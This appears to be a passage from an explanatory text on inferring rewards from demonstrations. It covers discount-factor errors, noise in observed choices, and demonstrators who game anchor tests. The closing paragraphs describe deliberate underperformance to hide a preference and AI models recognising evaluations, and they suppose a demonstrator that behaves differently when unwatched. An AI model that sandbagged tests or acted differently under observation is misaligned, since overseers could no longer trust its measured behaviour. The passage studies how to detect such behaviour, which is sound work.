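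The conclusion flips because two large rewards almost cancel. If neither reward could exceed 10, the same error in the discount factor would change the route's value by at most 0.1. The theorems concern the worst case, so they do not imply that every small error is disastrous. But an analyst who misjudges the discount factor at all cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 is the greatest possible difference. The only exceptions are trivial environments where actions have no effect on what happens next.

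False beliefs like M's belong in the last row of the table, because M is planning for a warehouse that works differently from the real one. A more flexible softmax rule will not correct that error. The analyst has to measure what demonstrators believe and how patient they are, or at least repeat the analysis with several plausible values. If discount factors of 0.85 and 0.95 lead to different recommendations, the analyst should report both.

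Skalse and Abate also prove that, for the softmax rule and any other continuous rule, even tiny errors in the observed choice probabilities can lead to the wrong reward function. Such errors are unavoidable with a limited number of observations. For example, if a driver takes each route about half the time, a few more observations could reverse the apparent preference. The proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which describe people who hardly care about anything. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding these cases by setting a minimum size for the rewards.

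### Demonstrators who recognise the test

Examiners generally assume that candidates want to do well, but there are exceptions. Job applicants exaggerate their virtues on personality questionnaires, and some people seeking compensation for an injury fake memory loss. Demonstrators may have similar reasons to mislead an observer, and anchor tasks give them an obvious opportunity to do so.

A person who tries harder on the anchors looks more skilled than they usually are. Suppose an annotator recognises the golden questions and gets 95 percent of them right, but chooses the better answer only 60 percent of the time elsewhere. If the analyst estimates the annotator's β as 2.94 from the golden questions and uses it for the ordinary ones, the estimated difference in value between ordinary answers is only 0.14. The annotator will seem to find the two answers almost equally good, when they are just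 not reading them carefully.

Feigned inability has the opposite effect, and may be more dangerous because it lets a demonstrator pass off deliberate choices as mistakes. Suppose P wants to hide a preference for safety from a supervisor who rewards speed, and deliberately succeeds on only 60 percent of the anchors instead of 90 percent. P then takes the safer route on 9 of 10 diverging tasks. At P's true skill, these choices are 43 million times as likely if P prefers safety as if P prefers speed. At the feigned skill, they are only 26 times as likely, and a supervisor who believes that nearly all drivers want speed might dismiss them as mistakes.

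However, a driver who is much more consistent on diverging tasks than on anchors may be hiding skill. Someone with a true success rate of 60 percent would serve any one goal on at least 9 of 10 tasks only about 5 percent of the time. Fatigue or practice could also produce this difference in consistency.

Clinicians use a cruder check when they suspect that a patient is feigning memory loss. They show the patient some pictures, then pairs of pictures, and ask which one in each pair the patient has seen before. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right. With 40 pairs, someone who is guessing has less than a 1 percent chance of getting 12 or fewer right, so a score that low suggests that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them. For drivers, a low score on anchors could also mean that the driver has a goal missing from the list. The check also misses anyone careful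 enough to fail only half the time.

AI systems can be demonstrators too, and they are increasingly able to tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to read records of conversations and tasks and judge which came from evaluations and which from real use. The chance that a model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random record of real use ranged from 76 to 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model tested from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that they behave differently in one. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that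 it was being tested.

The supervisor's best defence is to record ordinary work and pick out the agreement tasks afterwards, so that there are no special anchor tasks for drivers to recognise at the time. Demonstrators who feign inability on an agreement task then harm their own goal with every mistake. P would have to put people at risk to look clumsy, whereas in a test with no real consequences P could pretend without harming that goal.

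Even this defence fails against a demonstrator who suspects that someone is always watching and pursues the supervisor's goal on diverging tasks too. Such a demonstrator looks exactly like one who shares that goal. The analyst could only hope that the demonstrator behaves differently when it expects someone to check the work than when it does not.
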